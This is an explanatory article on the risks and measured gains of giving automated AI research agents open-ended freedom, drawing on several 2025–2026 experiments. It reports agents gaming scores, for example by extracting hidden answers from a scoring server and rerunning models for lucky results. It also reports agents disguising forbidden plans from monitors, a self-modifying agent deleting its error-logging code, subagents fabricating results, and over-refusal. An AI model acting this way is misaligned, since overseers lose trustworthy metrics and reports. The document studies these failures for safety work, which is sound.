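# Safety costs of giving automated researchers open-ended freedom to explore

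## What an automated researcher can be left free to choose

An automated researcher is an AI agent, or a team of agents, that proposes ideas, runs experiments and reports results with limited human direction. Each agent is a large language model that uses tools to write and run code and search the web, then decides what to do next based on the results. AI companies want such systems for alignment research, which aims to get AI systems to do what people intend, particularly because few people work on it. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* puts the number of full-time researchers on catastrophic AI risk at about 100 when OpenAI introduced its first GPT model and about 600 by 2025, still a small fraction of the AI field.

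Exploratory latitude is the set of choices an organisation leaves to its automated researcher. It covers the research question, the method, the measure of success, and the time, tools and access the researcher may use. More latitude may lead to discoveries that research with a fixed objective would miss, but it also makes the work harder to predict and check.

### One research cycle

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) describe a full research cycle in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They built teams of agents on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and gave each team one alignment failure to reduce in a small open model. One such failure is sycophancy, where a model agrees with a user's stated belief even when it is false.

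The cycle starts with four "librarian" agents surveying the literature. Five researcher agents then work in parallel, each with that survey, a leaderboard of earlier attempts and a briefing that names the benchmarks (standard tests with a numerical score). Each researcher agent searches the web again, ranks a few candidate methods and writes up its first choice as a short paper, with motivation, references, training objective and data but no results. The system freezes this paper before the experiment runs, so the agent cannot change its reasoning afterwards to suit the outcome.

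A language-model monitor reads the code and rejects any method that breaks the rules, and another monitor compares the code with the paper. If both approve, the agent trains the target model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. A separate evaluator scores the trained model, and the agent never sees the test questions. The result and a copy of the code go to a shared forum, where other agents can build on them. The agent repeats this process in fresh sessions, with a memory file of what it has tried, until 48 hours have passed or the scores stop rising.

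### Four choices

In that arrangement, people made most of the large decisions before the agents started. They chose the failure to work on, the three to five benchmarks that defined success, and the computing budget. They also used the operating system to block the agents' access to one further benchmark. The agents chose the method, but they could not copy behaviour from themselves or a stronger model, use benchmark data, or generate training data with a larger model.

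An organisation can loosen any of the four choices while keeping the others fixed. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) fixed the question and the score but not the order of work. Their nine agents had to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. The score was the performance gap recovered (PGR), the share of the gap a method closes between the weak teacher's performance (0) and that of a fully supervised strong model (1). Each agent received a vague starting direction and could then form hypotheses, analyse data or train models at any point.

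Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, also removed the metric. They gave an agent the research question from an unpublished paper and asked for a paper worthy of a leading conference. The agent knew that reviewers would apply the criteria of NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, but it had no benchmark score to improve and had to work out for itself what evidence would answer the question.

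The remaining case is a system that runs its own research programme, and the fullest description of one is a projection. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, 2026) sketches a later stage of automation in which agents invent new lines of research and the metrics for judging progress in them. People still steer at a high level and allocate resources, much as a funding body does with its grants. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in his newsletter Import AI (2026) that people's only meaningful role in the experiment with nine agents was proposing directions, and that the real question is when machines can do that effectively too.

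| Case | Question | Method | Measure of success | Time and access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues: fixed benchmarks, free method | People choose one alignment failure | Agents choose, within three rules | People choose three to five benchmarks and a check on general ability | Up to 48 hours; 30 minutes of training per attempt; web search; monitors approve code first |
| Wen and colleagues: fixed metric, free workflow | People set it and suggest vague starting directions | Agents choose both the ideas and the order of work | People choose PGR | About five days; isolated workspaces without the answer labels; unlimited scoring requests |
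| Kirgis and colleagues: research question only | People set it | Agent chooses | No metric; agent decides what evidence would suffice, and experts judge the paper | Six days; $3,000 of model use plus computing credits; open web and an email account |
| Bowkis and colleagues: own research programme (projected) | Agents propose directions; people steer broadly | Agents choose | Agents invent metrics; people evaluate the outputs | People allocate resources |

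Access determines what an agent can interact with, while the question, the method and the measure shape what it thinks about. It can be granted separately from the freedom to choose a question. The agent with the open web and an email account was working on a question people had set for it, and an organisation could also let agents pick their own questions inside a sealed computing environment.

### Directed and open-ended search

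Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, distinguish two ways of searching for something new. In directed search, people write an objective as a formula and a program optimises it, as when a classifier is trained for accuracy. Open-ended search has no fixed final objective. The experimenter sets up conditions under which new and varied artifacts keep appearing. An artifact is anything a search produces, such as a program, method, paper or agent.

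Biological evolution is the usual model for the second kind. It selects for survival and reproduction, and it produced human intelligence without having that as a goal. An experimenter who imitates evolution still rewards something, but chooses the reward by guessing what drives invention, and the rewarded behavior may be very different from the result the experimenter hopes for. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, add that open-endedness depends on the observer, because the output must remain both novel and learnable to them.

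By this standard, the experiments with fixed scores are directed search in which the automated researcher is free to choose its methods. Kirgis and colleagues call their task open-ended in the sense that no metric determines success, but the work still ends in one paper on one question. Only the projected research programme would be fully open-ended search.

### The argument against objectives

The case for giving up a fixed objective comes largely from the computer scientists Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley. The route to a distant goal often runs through intermediate results that do not look like progress, which they call stepping stones. Their example is the finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when the fingers in it pull apart. Getting free requires first pushing the fingers together, which seems to make things worse. A search that keeps only what scores better will discard such steps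 and get stuck where every small change lowers the score.

Lehman and Stanley call this kind of problem "deceptive", a technical term unrelated to lying. In *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives*, they add that the more ambitious the goal, the less information the score gives about which way to go. Deep neural networks are a plausible example from AI research. Ecoffet and colleagues point out that for many years the AI community could not tell what these networks would be good for. A rule that backed only the best performers of the day might well have dropped them.

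*Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) tests the argument on a simulated robot in a two-dimensional maze with dead ends that lead close to the goal. Six of the robot's sensors measure the distance to the nearest obstacle, and four indicate the direction of the goal. A small neural network turns the readings into steering and thrust. An evolutionary algorithm starts with simple networks and lets high scorers reproduce with changes, so the networks can grow more complex over the generations.

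The algorithm ran with identical settings under two scoring rules. Under the directed rule, a network's score was

f = b − d

where d is the robot's distance from the goal when its time runs out and b is a constant that keeps the score positive. Under the other rule, which Lehman and Stanley call novelty search, the goal plays no part in the score. The rule looks only at the place x where the robot finished and averages the distance to the k nearest finishing places of other robots, μ₁ to μₖ:

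ρ(x) = (1/k) · [dist(x, μ₁) + … + dist(x, μₖ)]

In the maze, dist is the squared straight-line distance. The algorithm compares each finishing place with those of the current population and with an archive of earlier ones that were unusual enough to be saved when they first occurred. A third version of the algorithm assigned scores at random, as a control.

On the harder of two maps, the robot has to move well away from the goal before it can reach it. The directed rule favors networks that drive into a dead end near the goal, and their offspring do the same. Networks that start down the correct route score worse because they finish further from the goal. The novelty rule rewards finishing in the dead end only while that is new. Once several robots have finished there, it rewards networks that finish somewhere else, so the population spreads through the corridors until one robot reaches the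 goal, which is rewarded like any other unvisited place. Lehman and Stanley compared each robot's finishing place with the goal only to decide when to stop the search.

| Map | Directed rule | Novelty rule | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 runs | 40 of 40 runs | 21 of 40 runs |
| Hard | 3 of 40 runs | 39 of 40 runs | 4 of 40 runs |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 2 of 100 runs | 5 of 100 runs | not tried |

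On the medium map, both rules always worked, but the directed rule needed about three times as many trials, an average of 56,334 compared with 18,274 for the other rule. On the hard map, searching by distance to the goal worked no better than chance.

The map with missing walls matters at least as much for anyone thinking of giving a research agent more freedom. The robot could leave the maze and wander over empty ground, where every new spot counted as novel but gave no information about mazes. Novelty search failed in 95 of 100 runs and did not do significantly better than the directed rule. Its success in the closed maze depended on walls that ruled out most of the pointless ways of being different, and on a human decision about what "different" means. When Lehman and Stanley described each robot's behaviour by its fitness score instead of its finishing place, novelty search solved the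 hard maze in only 11 of 40 runs.

It is unclear how far the result applies to language-model agents. The evolutionary algorithm uses only a network's score, whereas a language-model agent can read the training logs, find out why an experiment failed and fix it. Wen and colleagues report from their development runs that this can rescue ideas that a search by score alone might abandon. A fixed metric therefore probably misleads such an agent less than it misleads a population of maze robots. But the argument about distant goals still applies, because an agent cannot learn from logs which of today's unpromising results will matter in ten years. Lehman and Stanley themselves say that novelty search is not a panacea.

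### From evolved robots to AI scientists

Work on open-ended search began in artificial life, a field that builds digital worlds in which programs copy themselves and compete. In Tierra, a system from the early 1990s, parasites appeared, followed by programs immune to them, but Tierra and its successors all struggled to keep producing anything new. In 2019 Jeff Clune brought open-ended search into mainstream AI by proposing AI-generating algorithms, which would combine it with machine learning with the aim of producing general intelligence. Ecoffet and colleagues describe the logical end of this trend as search algorithms that in effect pursue their own AI research programmes.

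Hughes and colleagues argue that language models have absorbed human notions of what is interesting from vast amounts of human writing, and so can steer a search away from novelty that nobody cares about. The maze robots had no such notions. In 2024 the Tokyo company Sakana AI presented its AI Scientist, an early language-model system for taking a machine-learning project from idea to written paper. Its 2025 successor worked without the code templates that people had supplied for the first version, and Kirgis and colleagues record that one of its three submissions to a conference workshop scored above the acceptance threshold.

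### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

A crisp task is one whose success people can verify and on which experts agree, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment. Fuzzy tasks lack clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about them. Bowkis and colleagues, who take the distinction from the alignment researcher Jan Leike, give the example of deciding what a research paper implies. Many fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge. Anyone can see whether a picture contains a bus, even though the rule for recognising one is hard to write down. In hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, human judgement is systematically flawed. For example, nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted without evidence that a medium called the luminiferous aether carried light.

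The more an automated researcher is free to choose, the fuzzier its task tends to become. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a plain account of the experiment with nine agents, describes raising the PGR as a crisp task and acknowledges that most alignment problems are less neat. An agent that chooses its own method can still work on a crisp task, because a score measures its results. If it also chooses the measure of success, somebody has to judge whether that measure is any good, which is a fuzzy task. Bowkis and colleagues class steering a whole body of research as hard to supervise. Even work that looks crisp requires judgement. For example, an agent that tests a model for bad behaviour has to decide which behaviours to look for and how to interpret what it finds.

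An organisation has to weigh the possible gains from open-ended search against several risks. Small changes in the starting conditions of a search can alter its results in ways nobody can predict. Where results have no clear test, errors can survive review, and those that do will tend to be the kinds reviewers are worst at catching. Agents may engage in metric gaming, also called reward hacking, raising the measured score without achieving what its designers wanted it to measure. Broad access to tools and networks gives them more opportunity to take unauthorised actions. An agent with aims of its own could commit research sabotage, deliberately and covertly damaging its own research, including by withholding effort. A free search can also produce side discoveries, which are findings outside the purpose of the research, and some of these would make AI systems more capable.

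## Measuring what extra freedom gains

Measuring what a freedom gains requires giving the same agents the same problem with and without that freedom. Such comparisons are rare. Most published results compare agents with people, which shows how good the agents are but not whether their freedom is the reason. Four experiments from 2025 and 2026 are relevant. Three of them include at least one comparison with and without a freedom, usually as a side result, and all four report on cheating.

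### Nine agents and one score

Wen and colleagues let their nine agents choose their methods and the order of their work. The agents worked on weak-to-strong supervision, a problem that stands in for a future in which people have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The weak teacher was a language model with 0.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and the strong student had 4 billion. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people preferred.

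To calculate the PGR, let w be the weak teacher's test result, c the strong model's result after training on the correct answers, and s its result after training with the agents' method. Then

PGR = (s − w) / (c − w)

For example, if w were 60%, c 80% and s 75%, the PGR would be 0.75. The agents shared findings on a forum, and a remote server scored their predictions.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods, and their best PGR was 0.23. The agents, running on Claude Opus 4.6, reached 0.97 within five days. They worked a total of 800 hours and cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour. The difference in PGR does not isolate the effect of freedom, because the agents could invent new methods, had many more working hours, and could use unlimited scoring requests to fit their methods to the test itself.

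It is less clear how far those methods carry over to other problems. Wen and colleagues applied two of them to mathematics and coding tasks, changing only the methods' settings. The highest-scoring method worked on both. The other worked on mathematics but failed on coding, because it relied on the student's guesses from before training, which were much weaker on coding.

Wen and colleagues also tried one of the agents' better methods, with a PGR of 0.78, on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The method estimates how likely each of the weak teacher's labels is to be wrong, using the strong model's own judgment as a second source, and then trains the student on corrected labels. The best configuration gained 0.5 points, which is within the noise. They suspect that they elicited Sonnet 4's judgment poorly, since they tried only one way of asking for it. They also acknowledge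 that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data the agents worked with.

### Keeping the agents apart

The same experiment compared two teams of nine agents. Each agent on the first team started from a different, loosely worded research direction, while the second team got no direction. The directed team improved much faster and finished with a higher PGR.

Wen and colleagues attribute the difference to the spread of ideas. They had Claude sort every idea into one of eleven families, such as data filtering or self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. At each step they calculated the Shannon entropy, a measure of how evenly the agents were spread over the families:

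H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + … + p₁₁ log₂ p₁₁)

Here pᵢ is the share of active agents whose current idea belongs to family i, and an empty family adds nothing to H. If all nine agents work in the same family, H is 0 bits. If each works in a different one, H is log₂ 9, or about 3.2 bits. Six agents in one family and three in families of their own give about 1.4 bits. The undirected agents soon crowded into a few families, a failure that Wen and colleagues call entropy collapse, while agents with assigned directions stayed spread out. With only one team of each kind, luck could explain some of the difference in scores.

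Assigning a direction limits an agent's freedom slightly, but other restrictions hurt performance. During development, Wen and colleagues tried a fixed workflow in which agents had to propose ideas, plan, write code, run a quick check, train fully and analyse the results, in that order. Agents with no prescribed workflow did better. When an idea rested on an untested assumption, an agent following the fixed workflow had to go on to full training anyway, whereas a free agent would first design a small experiment to test the assumption.

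Generating a large pool of specific ideas in advance also led to much worse results. Many of the ideas sounded principled but failed in practice, and a few families of ideas were heavily overrepresented. These lessons come from development logs, and Wen and colleagues did not confirm them at full scale.

### How the agents gamed the PGR

The agents raised their scores in several ways that had nothing to do with weak-to-strong supervision. On the mathematics task, they noticed that the most frequent answer was often correct, so they could label answers without using the teacher or the student. On the coding task, they worked out which solutions came from the same language model, grouped them, and identified which groups tended to be right. They also got labels directly by writing tests for the solutions and running them.

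Another trick exploited the random numbers that training starts from, which affect the result. In an extreme case, an agent trained many models with different starting numbers, kept the one with the best test score, used it to train the next generation, and repeated the process.

In the most elaborate trick, agents extracted hidden answers from the scoring server. An agent submitted its predictions twice, changing its answer to a single test question, and the version with the higher PGR had the correct answer to that question. Agents used this method to recover the answers to the five questions they were least sure about.

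The researchers had not predicted any of this, and agents found new tricks after the researchers patched the environment. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was extreme, at around ten over hundreds of hours of work. With any practical limit, the agents rationed their submissions and the same tricks came back. In mathematics and coding, tests on harder questions did not expose the shortcuts, because the same patterns held in those questions. Wen and colleagues therefore used the chat task, which was harder to game, for the main search. They recommend testing any discovered method on entirely new datasets. They do not report how often the agents cheated.

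### Ten alignment failures

Chen and colleagues let the automated researchers choose only their method, and used a newer model and a more tightly guarded environment. The ten alignment failures they studied include deception, jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into helping with something harmful) and prompt injection, where a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it processes.

A method's progress on each benchmark was the share it closed of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score. Its overall score was the geometric mean of these shares, which penalizes uneven progress. A method that closes 90% of the gap on one benchmark and 10% on another gets 30%, whereas an ordinary average would give it 50%. If a method makes no progress on one of the benchmarks, its overall score is zero.

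Anthropic reports that the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and they beat the untrained model in almost all tests with Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents situations to provoke bad behaviour in another.

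The models lost some general ability. Their ability to follow detailed instructions fell with all ten selected methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Each fall was within the margin of error, but the check could not detect falls smaller than about 11 to 13 points. An earlier version of the paper, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, described the methods as preserving general capability. The latest version says "largely preserving" and drops "reliably" from the title.

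The comparison with human researchers also gave the agents an advantage. Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, who had up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures for which people proposed one, after an average of 6.4 hours. The people submitted their ideas without seeing any results, while the agents could try about 150 methods and keep the best. Because the scores are noisy, picking the highest of that many also overstates how well the chosen method works.

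The measured gain depends heavily on which human result the agents are compared with. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human proposals closed 20%, but the human figure is an average over six researchers. Anthropic says the agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human proposal. Chen and colleagues say they do not treat the result as a direct comparison, and see it as evidence for a division of labour in which agents find promising methods and people refine them.

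### Taking away parts of the method

One of their side experiments measures the effect of extra freedom much more directly. They repeated the search for a remedy for sycophancy three times, each time limiting what the agents could change. The basic restriction limited the agents to supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. One run also allowed self-distillation, which pulls a model's answers towards those of a frozen copy of itself.

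| What the agents could choose | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning, with public data used as it stood | 6.0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, with any data they could construct | 4.5% |
| The same, plus self-distillation | 18.7% |
| Any method within the general rules | 26.4% |

The agents gained almost nothing from freedom over the data alone. Freedom over the training objective, the quantity that training is meant to improve, accounted for most of the difference. The agents tried at least 150 methods in every run, so the restricted agents did not simply search less. Still, each row is a single run on one small model, and Chen and colleagues compared the results only on the benchmarks the agents were optimising.

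Web access made no detectable difference once the agents had a literature survey. Agents with a survey and no web access closed 29.4% of the gap, compared with 23.3% for the full setup. Agents that could not read each other's results closed 17.1%. These were again single runs, and repeated runs of the same setup varied by more than these differences.

Chen and colleagues also pushed two searches away from familiar ideas by having a language model reject any proposal it did not rate as surprising enough. This constraint raised the benchmark score on sycophancy and left it about the same on power seeking. In the Petri tests, however, the unusual method was much safer on power seeking and worse on sycophancy. Novelty can therefore lead agents to better methods, but benchmark scores did not predict which ones would generalise.

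In a larger-scale test, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to correct an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had less freedom in this test because it could create training data but not propose training methods. In about 60 hours it closed 65% of the gap, close to the 72% that the released model closed. This was a clear gain, unlike the result of the production test by Wen and colleagues, but the agent searched directly on the large model instead of carrying over a method found on a small one. The score covered only the ten failures.

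### What the agents did to the benchmarks

The quality of these results depended heavily on the measures people chose. When Chen and colleagues scored a team on one prompt-injection benchmark, its best method closed 70.9% of the gap. The same method closed 2.0% of the gap on one related benchmark and made the model worse on another.

In a week-long search on a model with 32 billion parameters, the highest score came from a model that had become safer partly by refusing harmless requests, and it failed a separate check for excessive refusals. The best method that passed every check scored less than half as much.

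A monitor based on Claude Sonnet 5 checked the records of all 1,601 attempts, including the agents' written reasoning, for deliberate cheating, and Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the attempts it flagged. They confirmed cheating in 39 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier score. One agent wrote in its reasoning that this was "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten, the agent built training data that copied a benchmark's format while trying to avoid the monitor's attention, and in eight, it disguised a forbidden plan when submitting it to a reviewer for the required approval. Some attempts fell into more than one category.

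Only one cheating attempt, a lucky rerun of a method that already worked, reached the top three on its leaderboard, and none became a reported method. The guarded environment probably helped. Agents submitted a trained model and never saw the test questions, so they couldn't recover the answers one by one. The 2.4% covers just the cheating that was detected. Anthropic is only cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of it, because the check relied on agents revealing their plans in their reasoning, and later models may not do so.

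### Whether assigned directions help

Chen and colleagues' results appear to contradict the finding that assigned directions help. They compared 30 runs that started from a human researcher's idea with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction, on the same seven failures. The agents did about equally well whether or not a person picked the starting point. This does not show that human ideas are useless, because the agents in both groups had read the same survey of human research.

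Those runs gave every agent in a team the same idea, whereas Wen and colleagues gave each agent a different direction. A further test, on jailbreaks, came closer to their design. It compared teams with no human idea, teams that shared one, and teams whose five agents each started from a different one. There were seven teams of each kind. The teams with no human idea finished slightly ahead, but the differences were within the margin of error.

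This may be because the teams' initial diversity did not last. Chen and colleagues measured diversity as entropy over eight families of methods in a moving window of eleven attempts, so the maximum was 3 bits. The teams with five ideas began at 1.9 bits, compared with 1.5 for those with a shared idea. That difference disappeared within about 20 attempts, and by the second half of the search all the teams were near 0.4 bits. The directions here only gave the agents different starting points, whereas those in the earlier experiment kept them apart, so this experiment did not test the effect of lasting diversity.

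The two studies also gave their agents different kinds of directions. Wen and colleagues assigned vague areas to explore, and found during development that committing to specific ideas in advance worked badly. Chen and colleagues gave their agents a detailed written proposal and told them to implement it faithfully before changing it.

The problems also differed in how well published methods performed. For weak-to-strong supervision, most published methods scored a PGR of about 0.2, so a team whose agents converged on one familiar family of methods had little to gain. For several alignment failures, a published approach already worked. On sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and the agents improved steadily by refining that approach.

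Across the ten failures, Chen and colleagues found no link between the breadth of a team's ideas and its score. They also found that teams reached about 80% of their final score in the first quarter of the search, before most had settled on a single approach. The easiest improvements tend to come first in any search, so this does not prove that variety produced the early gains.

Distinct directions probably help when the obvious approaches to a problem are poor and the directions keep agents from converging on them. Giving agents a specific idea at the outset probably adds little when they can already find a good approach in the literature. But the positive result comes from one team in each condition, and the two experiments used different models. Settling the question would require several teams working on the same problem, some with vague directions, some with specific ideas and some with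 neither.

### Two questions without a metric

Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 two questions and no score to improve. One was whether researchers can break a language model's "persona", its stable pattern of behaviour, into separate traits and control them by changing the model's weights. The other was how to build an alarm that warns users when a model for tabular data becomes less accurate because the incoming data have changed.

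The researchers who wrote the original papers reviewed the agents' results as they would a conference submission. They gave the persona paper 2 out of 6, a rejection, and the paper on the alarm 1 out of 6, a strong rejection. They did not object to the engineering. The agents had surveyed the literature, repaired faults on rented machines and run hundreds of experiments with almost no help. Both reviewers also found the agents' initial hypotheses similar to their own early ideas.

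The agents tested those hypotheses poorly, using small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and dropping ideas after weak experiments. The agent working on personas planned 42 hours of exploration and stopped after five. The agent working on the alarm rejected six approaches within fourteen hours and did not change course in the roughly 110 hours that remained before the original deadline. It then argued that a model's internal signals offered no advantage for detecting the change, which one reviewer called "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts.

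Feedback did not fix the projects' problems. The agents could send drafts to a separate AI reviewer. It raised many of the same objections as the human reviewers and never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision. The agents responded by adding qualifications and narrowing their claims. Neither agent started again with a new approach, although both had spent less than half of their $3,000 budget for model use.

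This complicates the argument against fixed objectives. In the maze experiment, scoring by distance to the goal made the search discard the routes it needed. These agents had no such score, yet they still discarded their most ambitious ideas early. Removing the metric does not help if agents using their own judgement abandon unpromising starts just as quickly.

Kirgis and colleagues found no significant metric gaming, and the agents even gave up attractive claims in favour of negative results. But there were lesser problems. One agent saved an access token, which works like a password, in its code repository. Subordinate agents invented or misreported results five times, though the main agent, which was told to check their work, caught each case. Some collaborators thought that settling so early for a negative result was close to gaming the task.

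A repeat of the alarm project with GPT-5.6 Sol, in OpenAI's own agent software, failed in much the same way, so the failure is less likely to be specific to one model or one piece of software. The agent used up its budget in just over two days, mostly on trying ideas, and had little left to test the one it chose.

Two questions are still a very small sample, and the reviewers, who had already answered the questions in their own way, knew that an AI had written the papers. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026), project leaders Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan also acknowledge that they are known for a particular position in the debate over self-improving AI, which could have influenced the study. They invited collaborators with different views and plan to repeat the test with newer models. More importantly for measuring the value of freedom, no comparison group of agents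 worked on the same questions with a metric. The experiment therefore shows that agents with this much latitude failed, but does not show whether less latitude would have led to a better answer.

### An archive of self-modifying agents

The Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) comes closest to open-ended search. It is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that would rewrite its own code whenever it could prove that the change was an improvement. Such proofs are not feasible in practice, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tries out each change and measures the result.

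The search program starts with a coding agent built on a language model. It picks an agent from an archive, and that agent edits its own code, for instance to give itself a better tool. The program scores the new version on coding benchmarks and either adds it to the archive or discards it. Because the archive holds many agents, the search can branch from several of them instead of always modifying the current best. This lets it keep some versions that lead to better agents later and that a narrower search would lose.

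The Darwin Godel Machine's score on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, rose from 20% to 50%, according to the course page *Darwin Godel Machine — Open-Ended Self-Modifying Agents*. Zhang and colleagues also tested versions without open-ended search or without self-modification, and the full system did significantly better than either. Sakana AI, which developed the system with Jeff Clune's laboratory, reports that the agents improve further with more computing power.

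Among the four experiments, the comparison without open-ended search is the best evidence for keeping a varied collection of results. It does not show that agents benefit from choosing their own goals, because people chose the benchmarks and the agents could not alter the archive or the rule for selecting parents. The agents were free to change their method, which in this case was their own design.

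The agents also gamed a check on their honesty. Coding agents sometimes claim to have run tests that they never ran, and the developers used the system to reduce these false reports. In some cases, The Decoder reports, the system found real countermeasures, such as flagging a false claim about a test. In others, it removed the markers that the check relied on. Mindplex's *The AI That Rewrites Its Own Soul* describes an agent, Node 114, that got a perfect score by deleting the code that recorded its mistakes. The developers discovered this by reading the changed code. They had confined the agents to a sealed environment and recorded every modification.

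Later systems go further. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes, guides its search by how well an agent's descendants perform, so an agent with a modest score can still be valuable. Other systems, including Hyperagents, let agents also edit the procedure for making modifications. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) credits these systems with gains across several domains.

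### Which freedoms have shown a gain

The evidence for extra freedom is strongest when automated researchers can choose their method. In the sycophancy runs, results on the same problem differed greatly between narrow and broad choices, and the Darwin Gödel Machine did better when its agents could redesign themselves. Both results depend on a fixed test that could quickly separate good ideas from bad ones.

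The case for letting agents choose the order of their work is weaker. Wen and colleagues saw a benefit during development, but the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study had the same freedom and managed their time badly. One possible explanation is that frequent scores help an agent decide when to continue and when to stop, which it cannot yet judge well on its own.

Extra time and access have not consistently improved results. In a week-long search on a model with 72 billion parameters, Chen and colleagues' agents found their best method 80 hours before the end, and the next 112 submissions did not improve on it. Access to the open web did not detectably improve a literature survey. An organisation could therefore withhold some access without an obvious loss, at least on problems like these, but the evidence comes from very few runs.

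Nobody has yet measured the value of letting an automated researcher choose its own question or its own measure of success. None of the four experiments let agents choose the question. Only Kirgis and colleagues left the measure open, and they had no comparison group. According to the argument against objectives, these two freedoms should help the most, because an agent could then pursue a result whose importance no existing score captures. The evidence that automated researchers would benefit in this way still comes from maze robots and the history of science.

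## Predicting where an open-ended search will go

An organisation that lets an automated researcher choose its own questions or measure of success will want to predict what the work is likely to produce and whether any of it could be dangerous. When people fix the objective, they at least know which score should rise. They don't know even that in an open-ended search, and some researchers argue, starting from a formal definition of open-endedness, that no forecast of such a search can stay reliable for long.

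### Novelty and learnability

Hughes and colleagues call a system open-ended if the artifacts it produces are both novel and learnable to an observer. Their example is a research laboratory that produces papers, observed by a research student at a different laboratory. The papers are novel to the student if, after any paper, a more surprising one eventually follows. They are learnable if reading the earlier papers helps the student predict the later ones.

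For the formal version, suppose the observer has seen every artifact up to time t and uses them to predict the artifact that appears at a later time T. The loss ℓ(t, T) measures how wrong the prediction is, and E[ℓ(t, T)] is its average over the chance events in the system. The system is novel if

for every t and every T > t, there is a T′ > T with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]

In other words, if an observer stops learning at time t, then for any future artifact there is a later one that this observer predicts even less well. The system is learnable if

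for every t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]

This means that an observer who has watched for longer predicts the same future artifact better.

The novelty and learnability conditions each exclude a kind of noise. A television showing random static fails the novelty condition because the observer soon learns that the picture is random and then has nothing more to learn. A television that keeps switching channels at random stays surprising, but it fails the learnability condition because the earlier channels don't help the observer predict the next one.

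Noise can be mistaken for novelty in experiments with language models too. *TerraLingua* (2026) describes a population of language-model agents that leave written artifacts for one another. In two of the conditions tested, the agents produced more novel artifacts than usual, but they were less complex and later agents built little on them. A laboratory that counted only new artifacts would have rated those populations too highly.

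Whether a system is open-ended also depends on who is observing it. An average Go player cannot learn much from a superhuman program's strange moves, but an expert can improve by studying them. A system may therefore be open-ended for a specialist but not for a manager who cannot understand what it produces. The length of observation matters too. AdA, an agent that learns tasks in a simulated three-dimensional world, begins to run out of novelty after about a month of training. A project of a few days cannot confirm that a system meets the novelty condition, because the condition concerns an endless sequence.

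### How a forecast goes stale

An invented example shows what the two conditions mean for safety. The loss is −log₂ p, where p is the probability the observer gave to what appeared, so it is 3 bits when p is 1/8 and 6 bits when p is 1/64.

Suppose a safety team studies a search until step 10, then writes its forecast and stops watching. Its expected loss is 3 bits on artifact 20 and 6 bits on artifact 40. Another team keeps watching until step 30, and its expected loss on artifact 40 is 4 bits. The first team's expected loss grows by 3 bits between artifacts 20 and 40, and watching until step 30 removes 2 of those bits.

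Both teams were looking ten steps ahead, yet the later forecast was 1 bit worse. The definition doesn't settle whether forecasts keep getting worse. If the expected loss were T − t, a team that kept watching would always predict the next artifact equally well. If it were T − t/2, the same team would do steadily worse, although the system would still count as both novel and learnable. The definition also sets no minimum size for the changes, so a frozen observer's loss could rise from 3 bits towards 3.1 without ever reaching it. An organisation that wants to know how often to renew its forecasts has to measure how the loss changes in its own system.

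Watching may also stop helping altogether if artifacts become too complex for people to understand well enough to give informed oversight. Hughes and colleagues point out that such a system would no longer be open-ended for human observers, because it would no longer be learnable. Their definition therefore covers only systems that people can still follow to some degree, and it excludes the most worrying case.

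### Are open-ended systems intrinsically unpredictable?

Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that unpredictability is inherent to open-ended AI and limits how well anyone can anticipate harm. They imagine a system that makes a series of scientific discoveries that nobody can predict at the outset. Most may be harmless, but one could enable a dangerous biological agent.

Their formal argument begins with the novelty condition. They assume that a lower loss on an artifact means the observer gave it a higher probability, which is true of the logarithmic loss for any single artifact. They then apply the same rule to averages and conclude that some later artifact will always have a lower expected probability.

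That last step isn't always valid, because average loss and average probability can rise together. For example, an observer might always give one artifact a probability of 1/4, but give a later artifact a probability of either 1/2 or 1/64, with equal chance, depending on how the search goes.

| Artifact | Probability the observer gives | Expected loss | Mean probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | Always 1/4 | 2 bits | 0.25 |
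| Later | 1/2 or 1/64, equally often | 3.5 bits | 0.258 |

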